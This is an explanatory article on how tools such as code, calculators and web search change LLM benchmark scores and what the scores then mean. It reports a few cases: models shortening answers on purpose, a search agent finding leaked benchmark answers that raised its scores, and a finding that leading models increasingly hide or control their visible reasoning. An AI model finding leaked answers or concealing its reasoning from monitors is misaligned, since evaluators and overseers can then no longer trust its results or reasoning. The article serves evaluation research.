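One of the problems is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash used algebra to find the set from 6 to 11, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script that tried all the pairings for many starting numbers. The script also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7, and the model concluded that its search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

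They are the only solutions, so a verifier that compares answers would pass the response. But the problem asks about all positive integers, and a script can only try some of them. The missing argument is short. If n is the smallest number in the set, no pair can have a product larger than

(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20.

The other two products add up to at least

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2.

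The second expression minus the first is n² − 3n − 18, or (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is greater than 6. So no set that starts above 6 can work, and the script has to check only six starting numbers. Without this argument, the search would be only evidence rather than part of a complete proof, and such evidence can mislead. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41, which is not prime.

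Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read ten suspicious solutions from each model and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. They chose these solutions because the other measures rated them badly, so the share among all correct answers is probably much lower.

### Did the reasoning really get worse?

The averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Right without code | Right with code | Solution with code preferred |
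|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 did not lose the head-to-head comparison, and they are also the two models that gained most from code. The other five gained only 1.3 points on average. So the models whose accuracy improved most are not the ones whose solutions GPT-5 liked less, which is hard to square with a simple trade of reasoning for accuracy. The step score did fall for both, though, and for Claude Opus 4 it fell by 20 points.

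The table also shows how a score with tools can mislead. With code, o4-mini scored 64.4%, close to GPT-5's 67.5% without code, but GPT-5 led by 22 points when neither model had code.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the tested models. This matters less than usual because each comparison pairs two solutions by the same model, so a bias toward its own work wouldn't favour either side. But GPT-5 may rate a derivation written out in full above one that cites a program's output, even when both are sound.

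The other two measures are weaker. The first counts steps as missing when a valid solution takes a different route from the reference. Even without code, correct solutions lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, so the measure evidently picks up a lot besides poor reasoning. With code, that share rose by only 2.6 points. The second measure, the step score, was 93.0% for GPT-4.1-mini and 57.5% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The researchers attribute this to step checkers' difficulty with long reasoning. A model may also solve harder problems when it can use code, and its solutions to those would probably score worse even if its reasoning hadn't changed.

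The shift from arithmetic to logical errors is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much the reasoning declined. Some of the decline depends on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically, GPT-5 rated the new solutions above the old ones 52.7% of the time. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 scored without code.

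### When a calculator lowers the score

Tools can also make a model get fewer answers right. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models school word problems, some with distracting sentences added, and a calculator. To find out where tool use helps and where it hurts, they ran each model in four set-ups, each adding one thing to the one before. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

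| Set-up | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons without tools | 90.72% | |
| The prompt uses the format for tool calls, but there is no tool | 86.76% | −3.96 |
| The model can call a tool, but the tool returns nothing useful | 48.84% | −37.92 |
| The calculator works | 76.60% | +27.76 |

The three changes are the cost of the format, the cost of calling a tool and the gain from its calculations. They add up to the total effect:

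−3.96 − 37.92 + 27.76 = −14.12 points.

The total is more informative than the parts. A useless tool isn't a neutral baseline, because a model waiting for a result may do worse than one that never called a tool. If so, the second figure overstates the harm from calling a tool and the third overstates the gain by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the total.

Comparing the answers problem by problem shows more than the averages do. The published percentages imply these approximate counts for GPT-4.1-mini's 2,500 answers:

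| | Right with calculator | Wrong with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without tools** | 1,860 | 408 |
| **Wrong without tools** | 55 | 177 |

Giving GPT-4.1-mini a calculator corrected 55 of its answers but made 408 correct answers wrong. There was little room for improvement, since the model could already solve nine in ten of these problems. Faulty calculations don't explain most of the loss. When the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer whatever the model typed, accuracy rose only to 82.24%, still below the model's score without tools.

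Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their view that the loss is a weakness under distracting text. On the unmodified problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.20% without tools and 75.40% with the calculator, a gap of 17.8 points, which is larger than the average gap. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, also had larger-than-average gaps on these problems.

All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the loss depends heavily on the task. On HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several passages, tools lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini was also the only model in the study by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues that got fewer answers right with code. The result is a reason to test whether a tool helps a particular model, but it isn't evidence that tools generally lower scores.

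### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started an argument about whether a test of reasoning should allow tools. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave increasingly large puzzles to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. A simulator carried out each proposed move and passed a solution only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

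One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

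Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three main objections.

**Some puzzles had no solution.** In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across under these rules. Apple used that boat for six or more pairs, so the simulator failed every attempt at those puzzles, including any response that correctly said the task was impossible. A program could have caught this before the test by searching every arrangement. Twelve people and a boat can be split between two banks in only 2¹³, or 8,192, ways, which a computer can search in moments.

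**The answers were too long.** Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments that models write. At that rate, the 64,000-token limit left room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. Models also sometimes cut their lists of moves short on purpose, and one output gave the reason as "to avoid making this too long".

The models could produce the general method for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen had the budget for only a few trials.

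The Apple researchers removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper, but defended the main finding. The 8-disk Hanoi solution takes 255 moves and fits easily within the length limit, yet models typically went wrong around move 40. They failed the river crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the length limit and suggests that they chose to stop early, but stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move near the start of a list.

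Apple's reply on tool use compares the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands. Programs that solve these puzzles are also well known, so a model could write one from memory.

Apple was right that the failures on short puzzles are real, but a sudden collapse is weak evidence of a fundamental barrier. Even if a model's error rate per move never changes, its chance of a perfect solution falls steeply with length, as it does for a long chain of tool calls:

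| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect solution at 99% per move | Perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A model with a steady 1% error rate per move would seem to collapse between 5 and 10 disks, even though its reasoning doesn't change. A steady error rate doesn't explain all the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for 5 disks but often failed soon after move 31 on larger puzzles.

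Later studies have found the same kind of limit in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning, but their formula for Hanoi, which multiplies the chances of success as the table above does, predicts a steep fall.

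Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) come closest to settling what difference code makes, in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They generate a random rule made of many terms, each depending on a few bits of the input. The model receives the terms found so far and a new set of examples, and has to find the next term. It must first cancel the effect of every known term in every example, so the exact calculation grows with each term, while finding the next term from what remains stays equally hard.

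Without tools, both small and leading models eventually failed at this, though the leading ones got further. When the models could write and run code, their performance did not collapse. The rules are random, so no model could have memorised them, which partly answers Apple's objection that having models write code tests only memory.

By late 2026, the evidence supports a narrower claim than either side made in 2025. Models without tools still fail when a task needs enough exact steps, but that limit is now much higher, as the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues showed. When a program can do the exact steps, a model that writes and runs one largely avoids the limit. The puzzles remain useful for measuring how long a model can work without making a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) uses them this way, with the best strategy in the prompt and no external tools.

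### Finding the answer on the web

A search engine raises a different problem, because a model may find a benchmark's answers on the web during the test even if it never saw them in training. Wang and colleagues credit Han and colleagues with giving the first formal account of this problem, in 2025. Han and colleagues looked for agents that reached benchmark data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Their method misses benchmark data on other websites, and an agent that finds a dataset hasn't necessarily seen the answer.

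Wang and colleagues distinguish three things a search may return: a link to the benchmark, a page with the question but no answer, or a page with both. They checked for each in the records of runs by Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, on six sets of medical questions.

The worst affected set was MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. The agent found a page with both the question and the answer for about 24% of the questions. It got roughly 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the others. Search raised its overall score from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the agent would also have scored 72.5% on the leaked questions without search, the leaks account for about 5 of those 15 points. The rest may be a legitimate benefit of looking things up.

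The two milder cases did not reliably help. On four of the six sets, the agent did better on questions where its search had returned a suspicious link, but on the other two it did worse.

The paper's headline figure, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, may be too high. It apparently comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those for which no suspicious link had appeared. The researchers' detector found an exposed answer for only three questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may reflect which questions fell into each group.

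Finding an answer online doesn't always raise a model's score much. For 60 of the 100 questions it was given from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so these pages can't have added much. They would matter far more for a weaker model or on harder questions.

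Restricting the search to reputable sources is not enough to keep a model from finding leaked answers. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it found leaked answers 78% of the time.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, keeping test questions off the open web, and publishing the full search record. The closed collection is the most reliable of the three measures, but it doesn't test how well an agent handles the real web. New questions also help, but only until somebody posts the answers.

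### How to see what the tool did

The simplest way to measure how tools affect a score is to run the model on the same problems with and without them and publish both scores, along with a table of how many answers each tool changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Agents' results vary between runs, so an evaluator should repeat both conditions before attributing a small difference to the tools.

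Paired runs show whether having a tool matters, but not whether the model used what the tool returned. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines this for six models that can call tools to inspect an image, using interventions in the runs to separate the effect of the returned evidence from the effect of making a call. Some models called tools without using the results, and most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of runs. A count of tool calls would have suggested that the tools helped much more widely.

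Models can also get similar final results when their reasoning differs in accuracy. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on the detective game Clue and gave them a table for tracking what was still possible. With the table, two models won about equally often, even though one made more incorrect deductions.

Logs of every tool call and its result let a reader check whether a number came from a calculation, a search or a guess. Many commercial systems don't provide these logs. When Wang and colleagues studied such systems, they could see only the final output and the list of visited pages, so they had to match the pages to the questions and check them by hand.

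Evaluators can also grade the reasoning, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Making the justification part of the task is safer. If the prompt for the six-integers problem asks for a proof that there are no other sets, a grader can mark the response down for omitting it, without seeing how the model found the answer.

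### People use tools too

A common reply is that nobody judges an engineer without software or an accountant without a spreadsheet. If a company will always give a model a code interpreter, the model's score without one matters little in practice, because it measures a skill the job doesn't require. This is a good argument for reporting scores with tools. Apple's exam analogy doesn't refute it, because a company usually wants the answer more than evidence of understanding.

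The argument is weaker when the answer must be justified. An engineer who uses software to size a beam is expected to notice an absurd result and to be able to explain the result to an inspector. A final-answer score measures neither ability. The comparison with people also fails when a model can look up leaked benchmark answers, because an engineer can't find the solution to a client's new problem on a website.

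Schools often handle this issue by allowing calculators in one mathematics exam but not in another. An evaluator can do the same with two runs, one with tools and one without.
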